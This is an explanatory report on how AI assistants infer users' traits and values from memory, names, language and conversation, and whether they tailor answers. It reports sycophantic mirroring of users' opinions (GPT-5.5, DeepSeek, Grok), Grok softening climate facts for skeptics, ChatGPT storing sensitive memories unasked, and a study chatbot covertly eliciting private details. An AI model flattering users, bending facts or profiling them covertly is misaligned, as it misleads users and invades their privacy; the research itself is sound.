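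Removing explicit personal details from text only partly prevents a model from inferring facts about the writer. Staab and colleagues ran online comments through a commercial tool that removed places, names, organizations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing the writers' locations fell only to about 55%, from 86%, because slang and passing references remained. They also simulated conversations in which a GPT-4 chatbot had hidden instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. An assistant that asks friendly questions can thus draw out signals that the user would not have volunteered.

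GPT-4 is now several generations old. In a more recent test, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 80.4% on demographic and socioeconomic facts and 74.6% on mental health. The overall accuracy was lower than GPT-4's, but the conversations and attributes were different, so this doesn't show that models have become worse. On average, the model offered guesses for only 43% of the possible attributes, so its accuracy on the rest is unknown.

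Staab and colleagues did not include religion or politics among the eight facts they tested. A model's ability to guess where someone lives is also weak evidence that it can guess their values, because few phrases reveal what a person thinks about fairness as clearly as "hook turn" reveals where they live.

### ChatGPT's saved memories

A language model does not retain information between conversations by itself, so memory features supply information from earlier conversations as text. In ChatGPT's original memory design, the model could call a tool named "bio" during a chat to write a short note about the user, and the system made these notes available in later chats.

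Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined such notes from real accounts. EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their histories and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The count relies on a search for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so it may have missed a few requests phrased differently, but the imbalance is too large for this to matter much.

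GPT-4o then sorted the entries by content, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. It found psychological content in 52% of them. That figure sounds as if ChatGPT had recorded a great deal about people's values, but most of these entries described desires:

| Type of content | Share of the psychological entries |
|---|---|
| Desires | 73% |
| Intentions | 16% |
| Emotions | 14% |
| Beliefs | 11% |

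An entry could have more than one type, and the table leaves out three rarer ones. Beliefs appeared in only about 6% of all entries, even though the category was broad, covering a person's values, self-image and view of reality. Dash and colleagues give the example of a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. Desires can hint at values too, but one entry recorded a strong wish to make meaningful changes in life, which fits almost any moral or political outlook.

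Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not have recorded sensitive information unless the user asked. But Dash and colleagues found that 7% of entries contained special category data, which EU law protects most strictly, and that 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Most of this data was about health. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average about what counted as personal or special category data.

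Most of the notes repeated or paraphrased what users had said. GPT-4o compared each note with the user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

In one of the weakly supported entries, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for bands like Nirvana. The guess is probably right, though the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. The larger problem is that the note leaves out the request, so a model reading it months later can't distinguish the guess from something the user said. Dash and colleagues also found that entries overlapped more with the user's history when that history included earlier memories, which suggests that old notes influence new ones.

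ChatGPT could have stored more information about users than it did. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate its note-taking and applied them to messages from which ChatGPT had not saved a memory. The models' notes added a good deal of new information, and between 55% and 59% of them had psychological content, a larger share than in ChatGPT's own notes.

### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

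The study covers only the bio tool's notes, and ChatGPT no longer depends on them. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT would also draw on all of a user's past conversations. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", began reviewing old chats and compiling what seemed useful. In June 2026 the company launched a version that could replace the list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that this system learns from many conversations at once and updates its memory over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. The new version started with paying users in the United States, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reported in October that OpenAI had extended it to more countries and subscription plans.

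The finding that ChatGPT created 96% of memories unasked therefore describes an older design. The new design normally forms memories automatically, without instruction from the user. An entry-by-entry count would also be harder to repeat, because the system keeps rewriting a general summary.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's new memory system makes better use of what users have told it. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI counts some unstated preferences among these. For example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions. The scores don't measure how often the system draws a wrong conclusion about someone's beliefs.

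Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for display, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A user who finds nothing about religion in the summary therefore can't conclude that religion plays no part in the answers. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalized answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped it. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT brings the subject up less often, but the chat or email it came from remains.

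### Google's Personal Intelligence

Google's assistant, Gemini, can also use material that the user never wrote for an assistant. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google connected Gemini to services such as Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. These connections are off until the user turns them on.

The main technical difficulty is that many people's emails and photos far exceed what the model can process at once. Gemini 3, which Google used at the launch, had a limit of about a million tokens (words or parts of words). Google therefore uses a method it calls "context packing" to select a small part of the material for each request. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches their email for the booking and flight times, looks for past restaurant reservations, and uses what it finds in the next step of its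 reasoning. This means the assistant forms much of its picture of the user only when the user asks for something, and a different question would lead it to select different material.

Venkatachary lists several ways this goes wrong. One is "tunnel vision", where the model relies too heavily on a single inference. For example, it may correctly infer that a user likes coffee shops, but then plan a trip to Australia around them even though that preference hardly matters to the request.

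The model may also mistake a relative's tastes for the user's own. Someone who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday may start to receive suggestions for metal concerts. Purchases are behavior, which the earlier evidence showed to be more informative than a name or a place, but a receipt doesn't show why someone bought something. A receipt for a Bible could mislead the model about the user's religion in the same way.

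Corrections don't always last. A user may tell Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The model can also miss major changes in a user's life, and might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. People also change their religion and politics, and their old emails would still suggest their earlier views.

Google says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about sensitive data, such as health data, but will discuss it if the user asks. Venkatachary gives no figures on how often Gemini meets this goal, which also doesn't rule out inferences that the model makes but does not mention. Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on the excerpts, summaries and inferences used to answer those prompts.

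### Asking chatbots what they have inferred

For a 2026 article that The Indian Express reprinted in July, a New York Times reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini to list everything they had worked out about him that he had never stated, and to name the clues. He left out Anthropic's Claude because its memory works differently.

Several of the answers were right. The chatbots estimated his income partly from questions about repairing a German car and from a contract he had drafted for a nanny. They identified a long-term foot problem from occasional questions about toe pain. They placed him in his early forties, largely because he never asked about late-night activities. Gemini had a record of a flight search from Oakland's airport. It inferred that he lived in a wealthier neighborhood from a motorcycle, the car and a rusty patio table, which suggested a house with a garage or driveway.

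The chatbots had less evidence for their claims about his character. One called him "addicted to the illusion of control" after he had asked how long a loaf of sourdough takes to cool. Both described him as a perfectionist, and he agreed, but many people would accept that description, and he had asked the chatbots to speculate about his blind spots. The closest they came to identifying a value was frugality, which they inferred from his constant search for deals. Someone may look for deals because they value thrift or because they have a large bill to pay.

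One reporter ran the test and judged his own results, and a few researchers tried the same prompts. The test shows that chatbots can combine scattered requests into a detailed profile, but not whether that profile existed before he asked for it. ChatGPT may have had only the question about sourdough stored and produced the remark about control on the spot. The clues it named may not be what led to its guesses either, since a model can give a plausible reason for a guess it reached another way.

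## Do assistants change their answers to fit the values they infer?

Assistants readily adapt to opinions users state. There is less evidence that they adapt to values they only infer, and the effect depends on the signal, the subject and the model. A different name on the account changes most answers very little, but a different language or an earlier conversation can change what the assistant says and whether it answers.

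An assistant can change an answer's relevance, its factual claims, the opinion it expresses, or whether it gives an opinion at all. In the savings case, adding a line about interest-free accounts changes the answer's relevance. An assistant changes its factual claims if it tells one user that humans are warming the climate and another that the warming is mostly natural. It changes its expressed opinion if it tells one user that abortion should be legal and another that it should not. It changes whether it gives an opinion if it shares its view on abortion with one user and tells the other that it doesn't take sides.

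These changes should be judged differently. Which savings account suits someone depends partly on their values, so changing what the assistant treats as relevant can improve an answer, provided it doesn't hide the other options. The facts about climate change don't depend on anyone's values, so a user's values can't justify changing them. Changes in opinions on abortion are harder to judge because there is no agreed answer to compare them with, but if an assistant agrees with everyone, users have no reason to give its agreement any weight. Answering some users and not others can be unfair even if every answer is sound, and users can hardly notice it because they see only their own conversations.

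### Names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's researchers tested whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. They took the first message of each of a set of real chats, attached names typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people, and generated new answers with six models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs without being shown which name had produced which.

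One message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time. When it was Ashley, it did so only about half the time. The researchers scored such differences as follows:

score = P(pair fits a harmful stereotype) − P(pair fits the reverse)

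The subtraction cancels out pairs that match a stereotype by chance. If both names led to each kind of project half the time, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman teaching projects and the man engineering projects. Another quarter would do the opposite, so the score would be zero. For Ashley and Anthony, the score would be about 45% if raters considered every such pair a harmful stereotype.

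Cases like this were rare. The average score for gender was a fraction of 1% in each of the nine domains the researchers examined, including education, employment, health and law. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, did worst. The researchers found that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, greatly reduced the problem. In a sample of 100,000 chats, they found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

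The answers differed slightly in style. GPT-4o rated the answers given to users with women's names as simpler, more light-hearted or less technical in 52% to 55% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Even this small difference is uncertain, because human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about which answers were simpler.

The average effect of a name can be tiny even if it changes a few answers a lot. In most chats a name makes little difference, but "ece" is ambiguous, and the model used the name to decide what it meant. The name changed what the model treated as relevant, which would have been useful if the guess had been right. The test covered only gender and race, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT would do with a Muslim name and a question about savings. Because the researchers changed the name but not the message, they could not detect effects of how people write.

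Small informal tests of three newer models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, suggest that a model can associate a name with a stereotype without applying it to a user with that name. When asked to write a story about a named character, the models gave José an income of around $42,000 and Wei around $111,000. But when users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed the same $4,000 a month for all of them. In all 40 answers about chest symptoms, the models advised taking the symptoms seriously, whatever the user's name.

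Another of these tests used conversations instead of names. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked what salary to request for the same job. Gemini estimated that the first user already earned $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000, yet it recommended requesting about $147,500 and $145,000, respectively.

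Recommendations for books and holidays changed more easily. The models suggested more romance novels when a request had emojis and a chatty tone, and more science fiction and thrillers when the same request was blunt. They may have inferred the user's gender, but tone is also some evidence of a person's reading tastes. Smaller open models changed their answers about money more readily. When the tester altered the internal activations of three of them to represent a user of higher social class, their salary recommendations rose by 141%.

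These tests were too small to establish how often any of this happens, and none of them covered religion or politics. They do show why knowing which stereotypes an assistant can produce is not enough to predict its answers. Developers seem to have trained recent models to keep these stereotypes out of advice about pay and health, where acting on them would look like discrimination, but not out of recommendations on matters of taste.

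### Conversations with real people

A conversation contains far more information about a user than a name does. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The people had reported their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. Kearney and colleagues placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it, and compared the answers that different groups received. They tested two open models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion parameters).

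The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on who was asking. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change was making extreme weather more frequent and intense. All but the salary questions required a yes or no, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each answer.

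In some subject areas, both models gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. Religion, age and region also affected the answers to at least half of the questions in some areas. If the groups had made no difference, about 5% of the questions would have shown a significant difference by chance.

On the 132 politically charged questions, both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men and to Hispanic users than to white users. They gave more conservative answers to older users than to younger ones, and to Black users than to white users. The last result doesn't match the politics of Black Americans, who mostly vote Democratic. But nearly all the Black users in PRISM came from Africa, so the models may have been responding to something else in their conversations, such as religion or the subjects they raised.

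The shifts were consistent but small. Kearney and colleagues found shifts of around 0.1 log odds or less for gender and ethnicity. A shift of 0.1 would raise the probability of a liberal answer from 50% to 52.5%. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400 a year. Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Larger shifts in opposite directions on different questions can also offset each other in an average.

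Some of the answers were unusually easy to influence. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues selected the question versions on which each model was most uncertain. The "politicized facts" included whether school vouchers improve results and whether bans on assault weapons reduce mass shootings, on which the research is less settled than on climate change. Moving from 50% to 52.5% on such a question is less troubling than changing a correct answer to a wrong one on a well-established fact.

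The title attributes the changes to "the way you talk", but what people said could also have caused them. In two of PRISM's three types of conversation, people were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. Some may also have stated their religion or ethnicity outright. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but didn't separate style from content. The experiment therefore shows that earlier conversations affect later answers about facts, but it doesn't show that the models inferred anyone's values from style alone.

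### The language of the question

The language of a question can determine whether a chatbot answers it. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, responded to questions about the Russian regime. Google's chatbot refused 90% of the questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English, according to Joan Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). These were older chatbots, and current ones may not show this difference.

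Google may have applied stricter rules to political questions in Russian, or its safeguards may have worked differently in that language, so the refusals need not have involved any guess about the user. But the effect was the same as if the chatbot had crudely inferred users' values from their language. A Russian exile who opposed Putin and a supporter in Moscow would both have struggled to get an answer, while an English speaker with either view would usually have received one.

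The language a user writes in can also change the facts an assistant gives. In research published in January 2026, Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda (Euronews, 2026). One question was whether the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged, a false claim the Kremlin has promoted. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer questions in English.

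European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the same questions in English. It also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's terms in 29% of its Russian answers, for example by calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup". If these figures come from the same seven questions, 86% is six answers and 29% is two, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

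In one case, Alice generated a truthful answer about Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. A company can therefore change what users are told by filtering the model's answers after it generates them. Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's choice of words is that those terms are more common in Russian texts about Ukraine, which the model learned to imitate. Neither explanation requires the system to infer anything about the individual user.

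### Political opinions in ChatGPT's memory

When ChatGPT stores a user's opinions on a few subjects, they can affect its answers about others. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. None of the opinions mentioned a party or a country. They entered the opinions either through ChatGPT's memory feature or as custom instructions, which are notes that users write for ChatGPT to consider in every chat. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored opinions. All the answers came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

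Getting ChatGPT to save the opinions to memory was surprisingly hard. It saved nothing when the researchers repeated the statements ten times, so they had to discuss their supposed views with it at length. ChatGPT argued against the Republican user's opposition to diversity programs through 20 messages and saved the view only when the researchers told it to.

The stored opinions mostly changed which suggestions ChatGPT chose and how it justified them. When the Republican user with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border and moving to merit-based immigration, although none of the stored opinions were about immigration. It suggested automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic user. When the Republican user asked how to improve the world, it recommended church programs and border enforcement.

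The answers changed much less when the question left little room for choice. Those on how climate change affects the world were nearly the same for everyone. ChatGPT also told all the users that voter registration was necessary, but it mentioned problems with the current system only to the Democratic user and the one without stored opinions. Each answer could be accurate on its own, yet the Republican user would learn less about the arguments for reform. Changing which points an assistant treats as relevant can therefore have some of the same effects as changing the opinion it expresses.

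The experiment was small, with one answer to most questions for each version of each user, and chatbots vary their answers anyway. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also compared the vocabulary of the answers using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On average, answers to the two versions of the Democratic user, one with memory and one with custom instructions, had a similarity of 0.30, compared with 0.24 or 0.25 for every pairing of a Republican with a Democratic user. But the two versions of the Republican user scored only 0.23, so their answers were no more alike than answers for people with opposite politics. The Democratic users' answers were also as similar to those from the account without stored opinions as they were to each other, possibly because both stayed near ChatGPT's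 usual answers. The evidence for personalization therefore comes mainly from the researchers' reading of the answers. Some of the differences they found, such as border enforcement as a way to improve the world, are hard to attribute to chance, but a larger experiment would be needed to measure how often they occur.

### What six assistants told users about abortion

Timoneda ran a much larger experiment, with 7,500 conversations and six AI systems. He tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 through their developers' APIs, and ran three open models himself: Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. These were recent versions when he chose them in July 2026. The conversations covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

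In the abortion conversations, a scripted user said they were deciding how to vote, described their view over several messages, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Five versions of the user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and in a sixth the user said nothing about themselves. Timoneda ran each combination of system, topic and user 50 times.

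GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and, if it did, rated it from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda excluded an answer if the two models disagreed about whether it took a position. He counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either, so a "refusal" could be a long and informative reply.

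This method separates willingness to answer from mirroring, which means moving the position an assistant expresses towards the user's. Timoneda estimated mirroring from the answers that took a position:

position = a + b × (user's view) + c × (number of times pressed)

The user's view runs from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal), so *b* is the number of points the answer changes for each step along that scale. A positive *b* means the system's answer shifted towards the user's view. The table gives the results for abortion.

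| System | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Mirroring (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | none to measure |

GPT answered most users and adapted its opinion to them. When the user had said nothing about themselves, its first answers averaged 6.79. The average rose to 8.40 for strongly liberal users, which means legal in nearly all cases and agrees with their view. It fell to 4.82 for strongly conservative users, which is a compromise rather than agreement.

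Claude differed mainly in how often it took a position with different users. It did so in about a third of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or fewer of its answers to anyone else. Only 65 of its answers took a position, too few to establish whether it also mirrored users' views. The script may explain part of the difference. The strongly conservative user wanted abortion to be illegal with "no exceptions", and when the user summed up this view, all of Claude's replies argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. An assistant may be more willing to oppose an extreme proposal than to take a position on the general question.

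Grok took a position in about 15% of its answers. When it did, its answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.07, meaning that abortion should be completely illegal, while its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 4.05, slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. So Grok adopted the opinions of conservatives but not those of liberals. In all 900 of its answers, Gemma refused to take a position.

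Scoring every refusal as a 5 and averaging the scores hides these differences, because several systems then look close to neutral. A liberal and a conservative who compared their conversations could still see that something was wrong. The results are also less certain for the systems that seldom answered, because their few answers may be unrepresentative. Timoneda checked how far this could distort the comparison between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. Under a fairly mild assumption about which users would have received answers, the mirroring held up for GPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not for Claude.

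DeepSeek and Mistral also revealed opinions before users asked for them. By the last time users stated their view, DeepSeek's replies scored an average of 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. When then asked directly, it took no position in most of its answers. A user could think DeepSeek agreed with them even if it never said so when asked.

### Facts, pizza and a new version of Grok

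All six systems gave much more favorable answers about pineapple on pizza to users who loved it than to users who hated it. This included Claude and Gemma, which had been very reluctant to agree with users about abortion. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a matter of policy, not a lack of ability. A system's behavior on one subject is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another. Claude took almost no position on Catalan independence for any user, whereas DeepSeek answered about two thirds of those questions, and its score moved from 1.74 for strong unionists to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence.

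Most systems barely changed their factual answers to fit the user's views. Timoneda scored answers about climate change from 0 (denial) to 10 (the scientific consensus that it is serious and caused by humans). For GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average scores for the most and least skeptical users differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma also followed the consensus when it took a position, but it took none in about half of its answers to skeptics.

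Grok's first answers about climate change averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing, but its answers to strongly skeptical users averaged 6.78. In most of those answers, Grok accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and in between a fifth and a third it sided outright with the skeptic. This is among the hardest to defend of the changes Timoneda measured, because the user's doubts gave Grok no new evidence about the climate. Every system, including Grok, condemned Nazism whether or not the user had expressed sympathy for it.

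Such behavior can change quickly. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 that followed the same script on abortion. Grok 3 mirrored both sides, averaging 9.24 for strongly liberal users and 1.90 for moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 averaged 4.41 for strongly liberal users and 0.83 for strongly conservative ones. If refusals count as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. Grok stopped agreeing with liberals, but the conversations don't show whether its developer, xAI, intended this.

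### From abortion to guns

Timoneda's users had stated their views on abortion before they asked about it, so an assistant could agree with them without inferring anything. These results therefore show how assistants treat stated opinions. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that stated opinions can affect answers differently from a label such as "conservative". To test inference, the question must be about a subject that the user has not already mentioned.

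The systems could infer users' broader political leanings from what they had said. After the questions about abortion, the user asked to be placed on a scale from 0 for conservative to 10 for liberal. On average, every system that gave numbers put the users in the right order. Grok's average placements ranged from 0.06 for strongly conservative users to 9.78 for strongly liberal ones, and GPT's from 0.33 to 8.44. But GPT gave a number in only 73 of the 250 conversations, while Grok did so in 248.

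A placement counted as right if it matched the script, which described the user's view on abortion and nothing else about their politics. A real person who opposes abortion might also support strict gun laws and higher taxes. The systems reasonably treated opposition to abortion as a sign of conservatism in the United States, but the test could not show how often they would be wrong about real people.

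The user then changed the subject and asked whether people should "just have free access to guns". If an assistant had inferred that the user was conservative and was tailoring its answers to match, it could now favor gun rights. Only Grok did so. On a scale from 0 for unrestricted access to 10 for a near-total ban, its answers averaged 3.08 for users who strongly opposed abortion and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. Among its answers that took a position, 35% of those given to users who strongly opposed abortion were just "Yes". It gave the same reply to moderately conservative and undecided users about 6% of the time, and never to users who supported legal abortion.

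The result is less certain than those percentages suggest. The 35% is 16 of 46 answers. The two judges also scored one-word answers differently. GPT-5.5 scored a bare "Yes" as 0, the most permissive position, while Claude scored both "Yes" and "No" as 5, a neutral position. With Claude's scores alone, the link between the user's view on abortion and Grok's answers on guns was no longer statistically significant. But Claude's scoring makes little sense here, since "Yes" to free access to guns is not a neutral answer.

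The other systems that answered showed no sign of adapting their opinions on guns to the user's politics. GPT's average answers on guns to the strongest opponents and supporters of legal abortion differed by less than 0.2 points, even though it had adapted its opinion on abortion. This seems to conflict with the older ChatGPT's advice about border security, which also went beyond the opinions the user had given. The difference may be due to the type of question. There are hundreds of reasonable ways to improve America, and an impression of the user can help a system choose which three to suggest, whereas answering a question about access to guns means taking a position. The older test also had far fewer answers.

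The order of the questions made an effect easier to find. The system had just been asked how conservative or liberal the user was, so its guess was already in the conversation when it got the question about guns. Grok's answers show that a guess about someone's politics can affect what an assistant says on a subject they have never raised, but not how often this would happen if nobody had asked for the guess.

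## Who is misread, and who bears the cost?

When an assistant guesses users' values from their group, its mistakes will mostly affect people who disagree with that group. Even if it is right most of the time, it can be wrong about these same people every time. For example, Grok's more permissive answers about guns might suit many users who oppose abortion, but not those who also want strict gun laws.

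### Errors that fall on the same people

Suppose 70% of a group of 1,000 people hold some value, and an assistant treats all of them as holding it. The assistant is right about 700 people and wrong about the 300 who don't hold the value, such as secular people with religious names or conservatives in a liberal city.

A guess could also be right 70% of the time with its errors scattered at random. Over ten questions, a typical user would then get about three answers based on a wrong guess, and the chance that all ten guesses were wrong would be about 1 in 170,000. When the guess is based on the group, 700 people get no wrong guesses and 300 get ten. Both methods have the same accuracy, so a developer who measures only accuracy can't distinguish them.

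Identifying the group more reliably wouldn't help the 300, because they do belong to it. How much they lose depends on what the assistant does with its guess. An extra line about interest-free accounts takes a secular saver with a Muslim name a few seconds to read, but leaving out the ordinary accounts could keep them from finding the one that would suit them best. Someone who has left a religion may also resent an answer that treats them as a believer, even if the advice does no harm.

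### Weighing the group against the individual

An assistant usually has some evidence about the individual as well as the group. Edmund Phelps's model of hiring, from the theory of statistical discrimination, gives a rule for combining the two. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write it in a form that also works for values:

estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × individual's score

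In hiring, the score is a test result. For an assistant, it could be how conservative a user's messages suggest they are. The weight γ (gamma) is the reliability of that score:

γ = variance within the group / (variance within the group + variance of the error in the score)

If the score contains no error, γ is 1 and the group average has no effect on the estimate. As the score becomes noisier, γ falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the group average.

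Suppose political views run from 0 (very liberal) to 100 (very conservative). A city's residents average 30, with a standard deviation of 20, and one user's messages suggest a score of 70. If those messages are only a few passing remarks, the error in that score might have a standard deviation of 40. Then γ, the weight on the user's messages, is 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38, so the assistant would take this user for a liberal. If the user had discussed politics at length and the error had a standard deviation of only 10, γ would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 62.

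A second user who wrote the same messages in a town with an average of 70 would get an estimate of 70 whether the evidence was weak or strong. Because of where they live, the two users' estimates would differ by 32 points with weak evidence and by 8 with strong evidence.

The formula also shows whose estimates are furthest off. Averaged over the random error in the score, the mistake about a particular person is:

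average mistake = (1 − γ) × (group average − person's true position)

The mistake is zero for someone at the group average and grows with distance from it. Yet under the model's assumptions, no other estimate from the same evidence has a smaller average squared error, so an assistant can make the best possible use of its evidence and still consistently misread the people who differ most from their group.

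Aigner and Cain didn't think this was discrimination against a group. If two groups have the same average ability and employers estimate it correctly, both groups get the same average pay, although individuals with equal ability get different amounts. Aigner and Cain considered such differences within a group inevitable. Comparing group averages is a reasonable way to judge a wage system, but averages are less relevant to advice. If an assistant overestimates how religious one user is and underestimates it for another, the two mistakes cancel out in the average, but both users get worse advice.

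### People with little evidence about them

A system relies most on group membership when it has little information about the individual, as with new users, people who have turned off memory, and people who keep their opinions to themselves. If someone avoids mentioning religion to protect their privacy, the assistant may rely more on their name.

Some systems use other people's data to make up for what they don't know about a user. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes Persona-DB, which finds users with similar personal information and adds their records to the text the model receives. This is a more detailed version of Phelps's group average, and it can help a new user who resembles the people it finds. But if the user resembles them in most ways and disagrees with them about religion, the system also attributes their religious views to the user.

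Evidence can also be less reliable for one group than for another. Aigner and Cain noted that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Under the formula, employers would then give less weight to a Black applicant's score, so an unusually able Black applicant would find it harder to stand out. An assistant that understood one dialect or language less well than another would create the same problem for users whose views were unusual in their group.

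The model's estimate of the group average may be wrong, in which case even typical members get bad guesses. Aigner and Cain assumed that competition would drive out employers who persistently misjudged a group, since they would pay the wrong wages and lose money. A company that runs an assistant has less incentive to correct such errors, because users may never learn about a wrong guess. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that giving a language model a demographic label was a poor substitute for asking members of the group. The approach worked badly for people over 50 when the task was to judge offensiveness.

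### Do language models pull people towards their group?

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether models move their guesses towards the group. They took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of its questions. The models answered first with no information about the respondent, then with a profile that included age, education, occupation and continent. In a third version, a simulated conversation about careers or investments replaced the profile.

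The profile made five of the seven models more accurate. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation between its answers and the respondents' own rose from 0.584 to 0.613. Zhong and colleagues then counted how often the model's answers were closer to the middle of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's real answers were. This happened 80.8% of the time for GPT-5.1 with a profile, compared with about 50% when they used another real member of the group instead of a model.

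Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but the figure alone doesn't show that the model made a mistake. Phelps's formula would put every member of a group exactly at its average if demographics were the only information available. The result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, is harder to defend. The profile lowered its accuracy from 0.599 to 0.550, yet its answers were closer to the middle of the group for 69.4% of respondents.

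When GPT-5.1 was given a conversation instead of a profile, the figure fell to 32.4%. Its answers had moved away from the group without getting closer to the person. Their correlation with respondents' real answers was 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, both lower than with no information at all. This is unsurprising if a simulated chat about investments contains little evidence about family or religion. In a further check with 80 real conversations, answers also moved away from the group for three of four models, but the check didn't measure accuracy.

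Models also sometimes give too little weight to evidence about the individual user. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped cues could outweigh an identity the user had stated.

### When people can check the guess

Users can seldom see what a system has guessed about them, but Facebook once had a page, "Your ad preferences", that listed the categories it had assigned to each user for advertisers. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin and Rainie (2019) surveyed 963 American users in autumn 2018 and asked them to open the page. Before the survey, 74% had not known the list existed.

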